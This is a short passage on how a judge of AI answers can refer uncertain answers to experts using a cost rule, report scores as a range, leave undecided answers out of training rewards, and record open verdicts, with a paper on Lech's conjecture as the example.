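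If an expert can settle whether an answer is right, referring it is better than rejecting it when the expert's time costs less than *pR*, where *p* is the answer's chance of being right and *R* is the cost of wrongly rejecting it. Suppose the review costs $200 and the judge gives the answer a 5% chance. Referral is then worthwhile if a wrongful rejection would cost more than $4,000. This makes referral hard to justify for a trivia question, but easy to justify for a plausible proof of a famous conjecture or a promising drug.

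Even without an expert, a developer can often leave an answer undecided. If a benchmark has 60 accepted answers, 30 rejected and 10 undecided, the accurate score is a range from 60% to 70%. In training, the developer can leave an undecided answer out of the group before calculating the advantages, so that the model gets neither a reward nor a penalty for it.

An open verdict can turn into a rejection if nobody comes back to it. The judge should therefore record which claim is unsettled and what evidence would settle it. For the paper on Lech's conjecture, the judge would record that Lean code covers Corollary 5.4 and that the main theorem still needs a formal proof or a specialist's review.
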